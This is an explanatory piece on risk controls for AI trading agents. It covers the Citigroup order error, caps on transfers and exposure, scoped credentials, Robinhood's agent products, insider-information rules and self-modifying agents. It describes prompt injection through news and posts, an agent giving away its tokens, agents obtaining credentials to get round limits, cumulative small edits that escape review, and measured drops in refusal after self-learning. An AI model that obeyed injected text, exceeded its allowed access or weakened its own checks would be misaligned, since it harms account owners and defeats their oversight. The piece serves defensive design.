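On 2 May 2022, a trader at the same Citigroup firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how the firm's controls handled the order.

The trader had typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, entering 58 million units of an index priced at about $7,684. The trader then checked the total in a field that normally multiplied the quantity by the index price, but its data feed was unavailable and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, as someone selling $58 million would expect.

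The software then put 711 warnings into one pop-up box that showed 18 lines at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The hard limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares for any one stock cancelled 58 of the 349 orders, worth $248 billion. The other 291 orders averaged about $670 million each and went through.

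No hard limit applied to the basket's total value, so a cap of $2 billion on each of its 349 stocks would in theory have allowed a total of $698 billion. A soft limit of $100 million on the total triggered, but its message left out the total because of the missing market data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

Citigroup's execution system blocked another seven orders and began selling the rest in small slices over the day, which prevented a far larger loss. Exchanges must run their own collars and size limits, as the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* sets out, but an exchange checking one small slice can't tell that it belongs to a $189 billion basket. Four more of Citigroup's controls suspended 242 orders while they were executing. One suspended a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order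 arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

The people monitoring the trading didn't stop it either. A desk covering for absent colleagues failed to escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The trader noticed the wrong exposure on a risk screen and cancelled the basket after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. The firm lost $48 million and paid the two regulators £61.6 million in fines.

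Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013. The limit was $4 billion in 2022 and would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup gave the London desk the same limit 11 days after the incident and cut the limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

Even a $4 billion hard limit is 69 times the size of the intended trade. An order ten times too large, at $580 million, would trigger only the $100 million soft limit. This combination is reasonable, because a hard limit close to the normal size of a trade would block a lot of legitimate business, but it relies on someone taking the soft warning seriously. ESMA recommends that traders have to actively dismiss such warnings, for example by re-entering the order's details. An AI agent could read all 711 warnings in seconds, but it would still be deciding whether its own order was a mistake.

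ESMA also says that traders must not get around a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. Article 15 lets a firm release a blocked order, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it.

The market fall that morning became known as the Nordic flash crash, and in 2024 ESMA and national supervisors followed up by reviewing firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had them, but their practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA now expects firms to document how they choose their limits, using quantitative data, and to record how often each limit triggers. Firms should also allow for the full range of signals their systems might act on, including those from generative AI. An agent's past orders are therefore only a partial guide to where its limits should be.

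### When the sums are wrong

Losses in two real malfunctions exceeded the 2% assumed earlier. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold, and Knight lost about 7% of its gross positions. At those rates, a $100,000 loss budget supports a gross cap of $2.9 million or $1.4 million, rather than $5 million. Two cases are too few to set a standard, but they suggest 2% is too low for a malfunction large enough to move prices.

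Prices can also jump. A stock that closes at $50 may open at $40 after bad news. A stop order at $49, which sells once the price falls that far, would then sell at around $40. A daily loss limit has the same weakness, because an overnight fall can take the account from no loss to a $200,000 loss without passing through $60,000 during trading hours. An owner who lets an agent hold shares overnight should therefore calculate the gross cap from a larger adverse move.

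Illiquidity is a related problem. The time needed to close a position is roughly

days = shares held / (share of daily volume × average daily volume)

If an agent holds 200,000 shares of a stock that trades 100,000 shares a day, and it keeps its sales to 10% of the volume, it needs 20 days to sell them all. Selling faster pushes the price down, so Article 15 requires firms to adjust their risk limits for liquidity. Citigroup had a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily volume on orders that bypassed its algorithms. The FCA found that applying the same limit to the basket would have cancelled every order in it.

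Derivatives can make the size of a position misleading. Suppose an agent sells 50 call options, each giving the buyer the right to buy 100 shares at $100, and charges $2 a share. It receives 50 × 100 × $2 = $10,000. If a takeover bid then lifts the share price to $150, the agent owes $50 on each of 5,000 shares, and its net loss is $240,000. A gross cap that counts options at their market value would have recorded only $10,000 of exposure at the time of the trade. Counting the underlying shares gives $500,000, which is a much better warning. But this method overstates the risk of options the agent has bought, because a buyer can lose only the price paid. A more accurate check revalues the whole account under a set of price moves, say from a 30% fall to a 50% rise, and caps the worst loss. For derivatives, the European Commission's regulation requires separate limits on long, short and overall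 positions, in units that suit the instrument.

Crypto perpetual futures, which track a price and never expire, add the risk of sudden liquidation. Zhu and Cai list leverage, margin and "discontinuous liquidation" among the features that distinguish these futures from ordinary crypto trading. At ten times leverage, a 10% fall uses up the collateral, and the exchange will normally close the position before then. A plan to sell gradually after a loss is of little use if the exchange has already closed the whole position.

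### Adding up agents, accounts and loans

Four agents with $5 million caps can hold $20 million between them, so a 2% move could cost their owner $400,000. If they run on the same model and read the same news, they may well buy the same shares. The owner can set one cap for all four, but then a single gateway has to track the total and count each order toward it as soon as the order is approved. In the earlier example, holdings and open orders came to $4.8 million. If two agents each request $0.15 million at the same moment and the gateway checks both against $4.8 million, each order passes at $4.95 million and the total reaches $5.1 million, which is over the $5 million cap.

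Accounts at different brokers are harder to combine. Suppose one agent is long $3 million of a stock at one broker and another agent is short $3 million of it at a second broker. The net exposure is zero, but if the price rises by 20%, the short position loses $600,000 and its broker can demand cash at once, while the matching gain sits with the other broker. Gross exposure, which is $6 million here, accounts for this risk. The EU regulation requires investment firms to be able to calculate their total exposure in real time, along with that of each trader and client, and to reconcile their records with those of brokers and exchanges. A retail customer with agents at three brokers has to add up the exposure personally, because no broker can see all the accounts.

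Loans can also multiply exposure while each one stays within its limit. Suppose a lender advances 80% of the value of any shares the borrower pledges. An agent with $1 million of shares borrows $800,000, buys more shares, pledges those for $640,000, and so on. If E is the owner's money and λ the fraction the lender advances, the total approaches

E / (1 − λ) = $1 million / 0.2 = $5 million

Every loan is within the 80% limit, but a 20% fall in the shares would wipe out the owner's money. To detect this risk, the leverage check must cover all the loans together. It must also avoid counting the same $1 million twice, as collateral for a loan and as money another agent is free to spend.

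### Withdrawals

Article 15 covers orders, so it doesn't address an agent that sends money away. Most trading agents don't need to do this. The simplest cap on transfers is zero, except to the owner's bank account.

Lobstar Wilde, the crypto agent that gave away its tokens in February 2026, had no effective cap on transfers. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) identifies its builder as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. Pash, who blogs as pashpashpash, explained the mistake in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had given the agent a Twitter account and a wallet with $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

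A software error then made the agent's session unusable, so Pash started a new one. The agent read its old transcripts and resumed the habit, but it no longer knew about the 52 million tokens. When someone asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, it bought roughly $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook the 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

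Estimates of the loss vary widely. Pash put it at about $450,000 and the OECD entry at $441,000, while *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) put it at about $250,000. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient sold the tokens for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. The effect of a dollar cap depends on which of these prices the gateway uses, but a cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked this transfer at any of these prices and still allowed the usual gifts.

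The agent could lose more than Pash's initial $50,000 because anyone could add assets to its wallet. With only a $500 cap on each transfer, 100 gifts could use up the original $50,000, so the owner also needs to cap the daily total.

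## What should an agent be able to see and reach?

An agent with a transfer cap of zero can't send money out of an account, but it may still copy its owner's holdings, account numbers and order history to an AI company's servers. A gateway that checks only orders won't stop this, because reading a balance isn't an order. So the owner has to decide, separately from any trading limits, what the agent may read, which accounts it may reach and which credentials it may hold.

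### Least privilege and credentials

Computer security usually starts from least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. An agent with $20,000 and a mandate to hold shares in large US companies needs to see share prices, company filings, and the holdings and open orders in its own account. It doesn't need access to the owner's retirement account or permission to change the e-mail address on file.

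A password is a poor credential for an agent because it gives the agent all of the owner's access. A broker can instead issue a token, a long string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The broker's computers look up what the token covers and refuse anything else. One token might cover reading prices and a single account's holdings, and another might cover placing orders in that account. An agent that only writes research memos would get only the first token.

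Tokens can also expire, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one. If the gateway allows ten orders an hour of up to $1,500 each, a thief with a one-hour token can place at most $15,000 of orders. A one-month token covers about 137 hours of US trading, which allows roughly $2 million of orders, enough to buy and sell the whole $20,000 account about 50 times. Expiry only works if the agent can't renew the token by itself. An agent that trades overnight needs a token that lasts until morning, so the owner gives up some of this protection for convenience.

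Token expiry does much less to protect data. An agent can copy ten years of order history in a few seconds, and after that it hardly matters when the token expires. For read access, it is far more important to limit what the token covers than how long it lasts.

The owner should also be able to revoke a token at the broker without the agent's cooperation. If each agent has its own token, the owner can cut off one agent and leave the others running. Revocation stops new requests, but it can't retrieve data the agent has already read and may not cancel orders already waiting in the market.

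### Robinhood's Agentic Trading

Robinhood launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026. Customers connect an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through MCP, and open a separate account for it to trade in. Robinhood (2026) said at the launch that the agent can access only the funds the customer deposits in that account.

Its reading access is much wider. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers and every position, balance, past transaction and watchlist. A customer who puts $500 into the agent's account may therefore let it see a $300,000 portfolio.

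Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* includes an early list of ten tools for the agent. Seven only look up information, such as accounts, positions and share prices. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, and the last two place and cancel orders. A customer who wants only a portfolio analysis needs at most the seven lookup tools.

Agents seem to spend most of their time on lookups. Roberts wrote in September that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood (2026) announced the same day that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, and most of those tools don't trade. The trading figures also support this. In October, Robinhood (2026) reported over $1.6 billion in agentic trading since the launch, or roughly $10 million a day over five months. If all 30 million daily uses were orders, the average order would be worth about 35 cents.

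By then, about 200,000 of the company's 28.7 million funded customers (0.7%) had opened agentic accounts. Three months earlier, nearly 100,000 customers held over $100 million in these accounts, an average of roughly $1,000 each, according to a company statement carried by Mondo Visione. Most customers seem to be using the separate account for money they can afford to lose.

The service started with shares only. Finder reports that agents can now buy shares, options and crypto, but can't place option orders that combine several contracts, and can't transfer, lend or stake crypto (staking means locking up coins to earn a return). The ban on crypto transfers is important because it prevents a loss like that of Lobstar Wilde, an agent that gave its tokens away.

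Robinhood also offers its own in-app version, Robinhood Agents, which it announced in September. Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and don't have to connect anything. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says customers review each trade before it goes through, unless they turn this setting off. Roberts adds that customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time.

Approval is weaker for outside agents. At the launch, Robinhood said that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and it warns on its help page that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. The agent therefore decides whether to show its owner an order, so the preview is no more reliable than any other instruction to a model. Finder reports that Robinhood is still rolling out its approval feature for outside agents and that some customers don't have it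 yet.

Customers also get a phone notification for every trade, a live feed of the agent's activity and a button that disconnects it. The notification arrives after the trade, so its value depends on how quickly the customer reads it. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat a task around the clock. The closest description of how this might work is in Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release. Their automations could run as often as once a minute, so an agent could act 480 times while its owner slept for eight hours.

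The testers' terms also say that disabling the agent does not cancel orders it has already submitted. Customers may have different terms, but the problem is general. Anyone who disconnects an agent in a hurry should check for open orders and cancel them separately.

### What a separate account protects

The separate account keeps the rest of the customer's money out of the agent's reach if the agent misreads a filing, gets a decimal point wrong or acts on a false rumour. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment or on anyone watching the screen. It's also easier to understand than most of the limits in Article 15 of the EU regulation.

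The account protects only the money kept outside it. The agent can still lose the whole balance, as Robinhood's disclosures warn. A customer who deposits $10,000 but is prepared to lose only $2,000 still needs a daily loss or drawdown limit. Regular top-ups also weaken the protection, since a customer who adds $1,000 after each bad month raises the most they can lose in total by $1,000 each time.

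An agent's account limits the owner's losses to the deposit only if it is a cash account, which doesn't allow borrowing. The testers' terms allowed for an agentic account with margin, meaning money borrowed from the broker, and included a warning that margin can cause losses larger than the deposit. If the owner puts in $10,000 and borrows another $10,000 to buy shares, a 60% fall leaves $8,000 of shares against a $10,000 debt. The owner has lost the deposit and owes another $2,000, which has to come from outside the account.

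The separate account doesn't protect the customer's privacy. Robinhood states that once a customer's data goes to an outside AI provider, it leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under that provider's terms, and that Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agents. A fraudster with a full record of someone's wealth and trading habits could mention a recent purchase to sound like the broker. The agent may also keep its own copy of the data. In the employee test, the agent built a memory from the tester's holdings and past conversations, and both Robinhood and the model's provider, Anthropic, stored it. Anthropic had agreed not to train its models on the data. A customer who brings an outside agent has to rely on the terms they accepted from its maker.

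Robinhood restricts agents more tightly in another product, a credit card for agents that it launched on the same day as Agentic Trading. The customer sets a spending limit that the agent can't change. By default, the agent can use one virtual card and can't see the customer's main card number or any other Robinhood account information. The company could presumably build a trading connection with similar limits.

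There is a reasonable case for the wider access. Suppose a customer holds $50,000 of a chip maker's stock in a main account and has an agent with $5,000 in a separate account. If the agent can't see the main account, it may buy more of the same stock and make the customer's overall portfolio riskier, even though its own account looks well diversified. Robinhood suggests using an agent to check a portfolio for this kind of concentration, among other uses.

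But the agent doesn't need account numbers or ten years of trades to avoid this mistake. Ordinary code at the broker could add up the customer's accounts and report to the agent that 40% of the total is in chip makers. If that seems too revealing, the code could instead block purchases in any industry above a set share. A customer who wants a full review could grant wider access that expires after an hour. Making every account readable by default is convenient for the broker and the customer, but it gives the agent far more access than least privilege allows.

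### How other products divide access

Coinbase, Public and SoFi also launched such products in 2026, but they limit them in different ways. The table is based on Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* and its review of Robinhood. Cells are blank where neither article covers the point.

| Product | Who sets the cap | Where the AI runs and what it reads | What the customer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
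| Robinhood, outside agent | Customer, by funding a separate account | With an outside provider; reads all Robinhood accounts | Each trade, where the feature is available and switched on |
| Robinhood Agents | Customer, by funding a separate account and limiting trade size | In the app, on an outside company's model; reads market data and the customer's portfolio | Each trade, unless the customer turns this off |
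| Coinbase for Agents | Customer, with limits on trade size and spending | With an outside provider | |
| Public's Agents | | In Public's own app | The agent, before it starts |
| SoFi's Composer | Customer, through the strategy's rules | In SoFi's own app | The strategy, before it starts |

Coinbase compares its product to handing over a gift card instead of the whole account. The comparison works for money, since the agent can lose only what is on the card, but it doesn't apply to privacy unless the company also restricts what the agent can read.

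The products also differ in what an approval covers. With Robinhood's in-app agent, the customer approves a specific order, such as one to buy 20 shares at a given price. With Public's, the customer approves an agent, which may then place orders nobody has seen in advance. With SoFi's Composer, the customer also gives approval only at the start, but can first test the strategy's rules on past prices and so has a much better idea of what they are approving.

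When a broker keeps the AI inside its own app, customers deal directly with fewer companies, but just as many may handle the data. Robinhood's in-app agents, for example, run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why reading can steer an agent

An agent that picks investments has to read things that strangers wrote. In one of Robinhood's sample prompts, the user asks the agent to weigh news and "social sentiment" about a share. In another, the user asks for a portfolio of "little-known tickers" drawn from news and industry reports. Customers of the in-app agents will be able to pay $8 a month for a feed that tracks social media chatter about thousands of US stocks.

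A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the articles it reads as text. Developers train models to follow the instructions and treat the articles as evidence, and the better models usually do. But no fixed rule in the model guarantees this. If a web page contains words that look like an instruction, the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The words could be in a news comment, a social media post or a crypto token's description, which the token's creator writes.

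Text can also steer an agent without containing instructions. A false report that a small company has won a large contract might persuade an agent to buy. A filter for suspicious commands won't catch the report, because it reads like ordinary news. Little-known companies are the easiest to lie about, since a few fake articles may be most of what an agent finds about them. Finder cites an academic review that lists vulnerability to manipulated or unverified data among the documented failures of trading agents built on language models.

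Lobstar Wilde's loss began in a similar way, with a stranger's post about an uncle's medical bills. Nobody had to break into the wallet.

A high rate of resistance is less comforting than it sounds. If a model resists 99% of manipulative texts and an attacker can try 100 different ones, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This assumes that each attempt is independent, which can understate or overstate the risk depending on the model. An attacker may also be able to test text on the same commercial model that customers use and keep only what works.

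Many small accounts can together be a worthwhile target for manipulation. Suppose a false story persuades 1% of 200,000 agents to buy $250 each of the same small company's shares. Their purchases would total $500,000, which could move the price sharply if the shares normally trade $1 million a day. Whoever spread the story could then sell at the higher price. All the accounts would be working as intended, with every order within its owner's limits.

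### Separating the reader from the payer

The part of a system that reads text from strangers shouldn't hold the credentials that move money. If that text manipulates the model, the model can do harm only with what it can reach. A model that can read the web but has no trading token and can't see the customer's accounts can do little more than produce a bad opinion.

A simple version of this design has two components that communicate through a fixed form. The reading component reads news and posts about a company and fills in the ticker, a score from −2 to +2, a reason chosen from a preset list, and the type of source. Ordinary code checks the form and discards anything that doesn't fit it. The trading component sees the form and the account, but never the original text. If a post tells the agent to send money to a stranger, the trading component never receives the request, because the form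 has no field for it. The reason must come from a list because a free-text summary could include the post's manipulative wording.

The score may still be wrong, so the owner should also limit how far it can move the target for a holding. If each point moves the target by at most 0.5% of the $20,000 account, the most extreme score moves it by 1%, or $200. Ten false articles on ten days could still move it by $2,000, so the code should also cap the combined effect, say at 3%, or $600. The code could also ignore anonymous posts unless a company filing supports them.

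The drawback of this design is that the trading part can't go back to the article to check a detail, and a five-point score loses most of what a good analyst would notice. For a strategy based on close reading, such as comparing the wording of two annual reports, the loss of detail could be large. In that case, an owner might let the trading part read a short list of sources that are hard to fake, such as filings taken directly from the regulator's website. Companies sometimes lie in their filings, but outsiders can't easily insert text into them.

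A single connected agent, like those in Robinhood's MCP arrangement, can read the customer's accounts, read the news and place orders. The separate account limits what the agent can lose through trading, but it doesn't stop the agent from repeating the customer's account details to a website or another tool it has permission to use. Customers can reduce that risk by not connecting the same agent to their e-mail or to a browser that can fill in forms.

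### Inside information

Access to confidential information can make an agent's trades unlawful. A finance director's AI assistant may read board papers, sales forecasts and plans for a takeover. If it also manages the director's investments, it may be unable to trade the company's shares lawfully, however sensible the trade looks.

An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, discusses the problem under the UK Market Abuse Regulation. The regulation forbids a person with inside information from using it to deal, directly or indirectly. The test is whether the information influenced the trade, even if the employee didn't place it.

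One of its examples shows how an executive could act on inside information through an apparently fixed rule. The executive has a £1 million portfolio that includes £250,000 of their employer's shares, and tells an agent to keep those shares below 25% of the total. The executive then moves £200,000 of cash to an account the agent doesn't monitor. The shares now make up 31% of the remaining £800,000, so the agent has to sell £50,000 of them and keep the proceeds as cash to get back to 25%. There may be nothing wrong with this if the executive moved the cash to buy a house. But if they moved it because they knew that next week's results would be bad, they may have used inside information without giving any instruction to sell.

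A vaguer mandate makes this harder to judge. If the executive asks the agent to manage the exposure "prudently", almost anything the agent learns could affect its decision. The law makes some allowance for trades that a person was already obliged to make when they learned the information, but a standing instruction that the executive can withdraw at any time may not count as an obligation.

Under Rule 10b5-1 in the US, an insider can hand trading discretion to another person who doesn't have the inside information, provided the insider keeps no influence over whether, when or how the trades occur. This isn't a defence in the UK, and an agent isn't obviously "another person", but the rule suggests a sound arrangement in which the investing agent gets its mandate in advance and afterwards can receive neither confidential information nor new hints from its owner.

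Using two AI products isn't enough to ensure this separation because, as the Mondaq article points out, they can still share memory, credentials, stored data or connections to other software. If the work assistant saves a note about a takeover in a folder that the investing agent can search, the separation has failed even though the two agents never communicate directly. Information can also reach the investing agent through its owner, since no access control stops an executive from typing a new instruction based on what they know.

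The same applies to clients' confidential information. Banks have long used information barriers to separate staff who advise on takeovers from staff who trade. An agent with a search token for the whole firm's documents would cross such a barrier in one query. The remedy is again a narrower token, limited to one desk's documents, along with clearing the agent's memory whenever it moves across the barrier.

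For an ordinary employee, the gateway can remove most of the danger with a fixed rule that refuses every order for shares in the employer or any other company on the employer's restricted list. A personal broker can't be expected to know that list. Under Robinhood's terms for its own employee testers, the testers were responsible for configuring the agent to follow restricted lists and blackout periods, and the company had no obligation to enforce these through the agent.

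The rule should be in place before the agent starts trading, because stopping the agent later can create a legal problem. The UK prohibition also covers using inside information to cancel or change an existing order. An employee who hears bad news at work and then cancels the agent's pending order to buy the company's shares may have broken the law. The law may treat preventing a future order differently, but the employee shouldn't have to work that out after hearing the news.

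Senior managers face further restrictions even when they know nothing confidential. UK rules bar them from most trading in their company's shares during closed periods, such as the weeks before annual results, and require them to report their trades. In 2024, in a case that did not involve AI, the FCA fined András Sebők, a former executive of the airline Wizz Air, £123,500 for trading during closed periods and failing to report transactions. An agent could commit both breaches while its owner is asleep, so a manager's agent needs the company's calendar of closed periods in its gateway as well as a list of forbidden shares.

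## Who may approve new tools, code and sub-agents?

The limits described so far assume that a system stays as it was when its owner set them. That assumption fails if the agent can install software or edit its own instructions. An agent that has a price feed and one account on Monday could, by Friday, also have a new data connector, a program it wrote itself and three sub-agents, which are further agents it starts to do part of its work. It would then be placing orders with a setup its owner had not tested.

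### Six kinds of self-extension

The approvers in the last column below are a cautious default for a small account, not a legal standard.

| Change | What it adds | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an outside tool | New data or actions, plus anything else its author put in the code | A person, every time |
| Writing new code | New calculations, and any action the code has permission to take | Fixed tests if it only calculates, a person if it can reach an account or the internet |
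| Rewriting instructions or memory | Different decisions from the same data and tools | Fixed tests for small edits, a person once they add up |
| Creating sub-agents | More work and more orders at the same time | Ordinary code, within a budget a person has set |
| Obtaining credentials or accounts | Routes around the existing gateway | A person, every time |
| Reinvesting profits | Larger positions under the same percentage limits | Ordinary code up to a dollar cap, a person above it |

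*EvolveTrade* (2026) describes a trading agent that uses its past trades and portfolio results to update its own system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In *AlgoEvolve* (Sharma and Shroff, 2026), a model writes trading strategies as Python programs, and an outer loop rewrites the prompts that guide the writing. Approving the original prompts would not amount to approving the later prompts or the programs.

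CMS reports that ESMA considers investment firms fully and solely responsible for following the EU's trading rules, even when they use third-party algorithms.

Credentials need the strictest controls, because an agent that opens an account at a second broker can trade there without any of the owner's limits. It can do this without breaking in anywhere, for example by using a password it finds in a folder it can search or by filling in a sign-up form.

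Reinvested profits are the easiest to overlook, because nobody edits anything. If the $20,000 account gains 2% a month and the agent reinvests the gains, the account reaches $40,000 after about three years. The 10% limit on any one company then grows from $2,000 to $4,000 without anyone approving larger positions. The owner can prevent this by also setting the limit in dollars, or by moving profits to a bank account every quarter.

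### Why inherited permissions are not enough

As a basic rule, nothing an agent creates may have more permissions than the agent itself. An agent that may only buy shares, in orders of up to $1,500, can't create a sub-agent that trades options or write a program that transfers money. Ordinary code has to enforce this. When the agent requests a token for a sub-agent, the code compares the request with the agent's own permissions and removes anything extra. The same check applies when the sub-agent creates agents of its own.

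The rule fails if the code copies the creator's limits to each sub-agent instead of dividing them. If an agent limited to ten $1,500 orders an hour creates five sub-agents with the same limit, together they can place $75,000 of orders an hour, although none has more permission than its creator. So the sub-agents' money and order limits have to be subtracted from the creator's. Five sub-agents could get two orders an hour each, which would leave none for the creator. When the owner revokes the creator's token, its sub-agents' tokens should stop working too.

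Combinations of tools are harder to control. Suppose a financial adviser's agent has a tool that reads clients' holdings but can't send anything outside the firm, so a reviewer approves it. Months later, the agent requests a tool that makes charts by posting numbers to an outside website. A reviewer approves that too, because the charting tool can't read client data. The agent can now read a client's holdings and post them to the website to make a chart for a report, disclosing confidential data without exceeding its permissions.

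Splitting the tools between two agents doesn't help if the agents can exchange messages. The main agent could keep the client data and create a sub-agent that can only make charts. The sub-agent has fewer permissions than its creator, as the rule requires, but the holdings still leave the firm when the main agent requests a chart from it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how often problems like this occur. They gave eight language models 25 pairs of tasks, in which an agent could create a tool during a harmless task and then reuse it in a similar task with a hidden security risk. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In 34.5% of cases the tool itself was flawed, and in the other 31% it was secure but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check between steps. Even a perfect inspection of every new tool would therefore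 have missed nearly half the failures.

Reviewing every combination isn't practical either, because twenty tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A firm can instead label each tool by what it does, using a short list such as "reads private data", "reads text from strangers", "sends data outside" and "moves money". Four labels make only six pairs, and a person can decide in advance which pairs to forbid. The gateway then refuses any new tool that would give an agent both labels in a forbidden pair. It treats agents that can message each other as one agent. In the adviser's case, it would refuse the charting website. That blocks a legitimate use, but the firm can install charting software on its own computers.

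### A meta agent that edits the others

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a detailed design for controlled self-modification. The system, built for institutional investors, uses 44 agents to forecast returns and divide a portfolio among broad asset classes such as US shares and government bonds. A meta agent reviews the results and edits the other agents.

After each rebalancing, the meta agent compares past forecasts with actual returns over a rolling three-year window. It measures how often the system correctly identified the state of the economy, whether the asset classes with the highest forecasts did best, how often trading signals had the right direction, and how large each forecasting method's errors were. It looks for systematic weaknesses, tests possible fixes on historical data, and then edits prompts, Python code and "skill files" (written instructions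 that several agents share). For example, if one method keeps overestimating share returns late in an economic expansion, the meta agent might give that method less weight and tell the agent that chooses between methods to rely more on valuations when shares are expensive.

The meta agent can edit only a declared set of files. This set excludes the investment policy statement and the files that govern compliance with it. A person must approve any change above a materiality threshold, while smaller changes take effect automatically. The system logs the evidence, reasoning and exact edit for every change, and the investment committee can review the log.

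The code that measures risk and the data it uses belong on the protected list, along with the policy itself. The example policy caps tracking error, a measure of how far the portfolio's returns may stray from a benchmark's, at 6%, but ordinary code estimates the tracking error. If an edit made those estimates 20% too low, a portfolio with a true tracking error of 7% would show 5.6% and pass, even though the limit hadn't changed.

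The three-year window is also short for judging forecasts of this kind. Returns on large US shares typically vary by 16 percentage points from year to year, so a three-year average can easily be 9 points (16 / √3) above or below the long-run average by chance. In the system's March 2026 run, the agent covering those shares cut its forecast from 7.9% to 6.8% a year. Three years of returns can't show which forecast was better. The forecasts also look three years ahead, so each window holds only one full forecast period. The meta agent has other evidence, including results for 18 asset classes, but many of those classes rise and fall together.

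Ang and colleagues accept that it will take time to find out whether the edits improve results. Until then, the case for letting small edits through automatically depends on those edits being harmless.

### When small changes become a large one

A materiality threshold applied to each edit separately can easily miss a large cumulative change. Suppose a person must approve any edit that changes the typical position size by more than 10%, and the agent makes ten edits that each raise it by 3%. No edit needs approval, but together they make positions 34% larger (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). This can happen through a series of sensible small improvements, even if the agent isn't trying to avoid review.

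A cumulative threshold measures each new version against the last one a person approved, not the version just before it. In this example, three edits add up to 9.3% and the fourth brings the total to 12.6%, so the fourth edit goes to a person. The reviewer should see the whole difference since the last approval, because approving the fourth edit after looking only at its 3% would reset the starting point without anyone having reviewed the other 9.3%.

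An edit might leave total position size unchanged but move half the portfolio into one industry, so the comparison should also cover concentration, turnover and the share of decisions that differ between the two versions. Limiting the number of edits between reviews also helps, because two edits can cancel out in the figures but still change how the system works.

EU supervisors already add up changes to another kind of financial model. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025) covers the internal models some banks use to calculate the capital they need against market losses. A change needs the supervisor's permission if it moves at least one relevant risk figure by 1% on the first day of testing and also either raises the combined figure by at least 15% or lowers it by at least 10%. The stricter limit on decreases is sensible, because a bank that measures less risk can hold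 less capital.

If a bank submits several related changes separately, the supervisor must treat them as one. It must also separate unrelated changes submitted together, because one that raises measured risk by 20% and another that lowers it by 15% would almost cancel out if assessed as a pair. Some changes, such as switching to a fundamentally different method of calculating losses, need permission whatever their numerical effect. A trading firm could make a similar list of changes to its agents that always need permission, starting with new credentials and any tool that sends data outside the firm.

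For algorithmic trading, EU law requires human review but sets no numerical threshold. Better Regulation's *Article 11 Management of material changes* requires a person designated by senior management to review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made, with larger changes reviewed in more depth. The firm must also tell the traders in charge and the compliance and risk staff about any change to what its systems do. Knight Capital's faulty update in 2012 went live without any such review.

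ESMA's definition of a material change includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, which even one new sentence in a prompt can do. Read literally, the definition would require a person to review almost every edit a trading agent makes, including many that a design like Ang and colleagues' would let through automatically. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* reports that ESMA also expects firms to manage the risk of small changes building up into an untested material change in a model's output. A firm could reasonably allow automatic edits in a test environment and have a person review them in batches before they go live.

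### Two Sigma's unprotected models

A review rule has little effect if people can change the system without review. In January 2025, the SEC announced a settlement with Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades largely by computer model. According to the SEC's announcement, carried by Newsfile as *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities*, employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make investment decisions it would not otherwise have made.

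Two Sigma repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The settlement also covered a separate breach of the SEC's whistleblower protection rule, so the penalties weren't only for poor change control.

Prosecutors later charged the employee with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to Foley's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), the indictment alleges that he changed the models' parameters again after the firm uncovered the scheme, to conceal what he had done. The allegations suggest that an employee or agent who can change a model shouldn't be able to change the record of its earlier settings.

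An agent that can write to the live settings could make the same kind of change by mistake, even though the case involved no language model and a meta agent has no bonus to protect. Removing its write access would prevent this. On a home computer, the owner can run the agent under a user account that can read the agent's program files but not change them, and have it save proposed changes in another folder.

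### Measured drift in safety and quality

Several studies have tested agents that learn from their own work, and most found that safety got worse. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent a memory of strategies from ordinary programming tasks it had done earlier, without retraining the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

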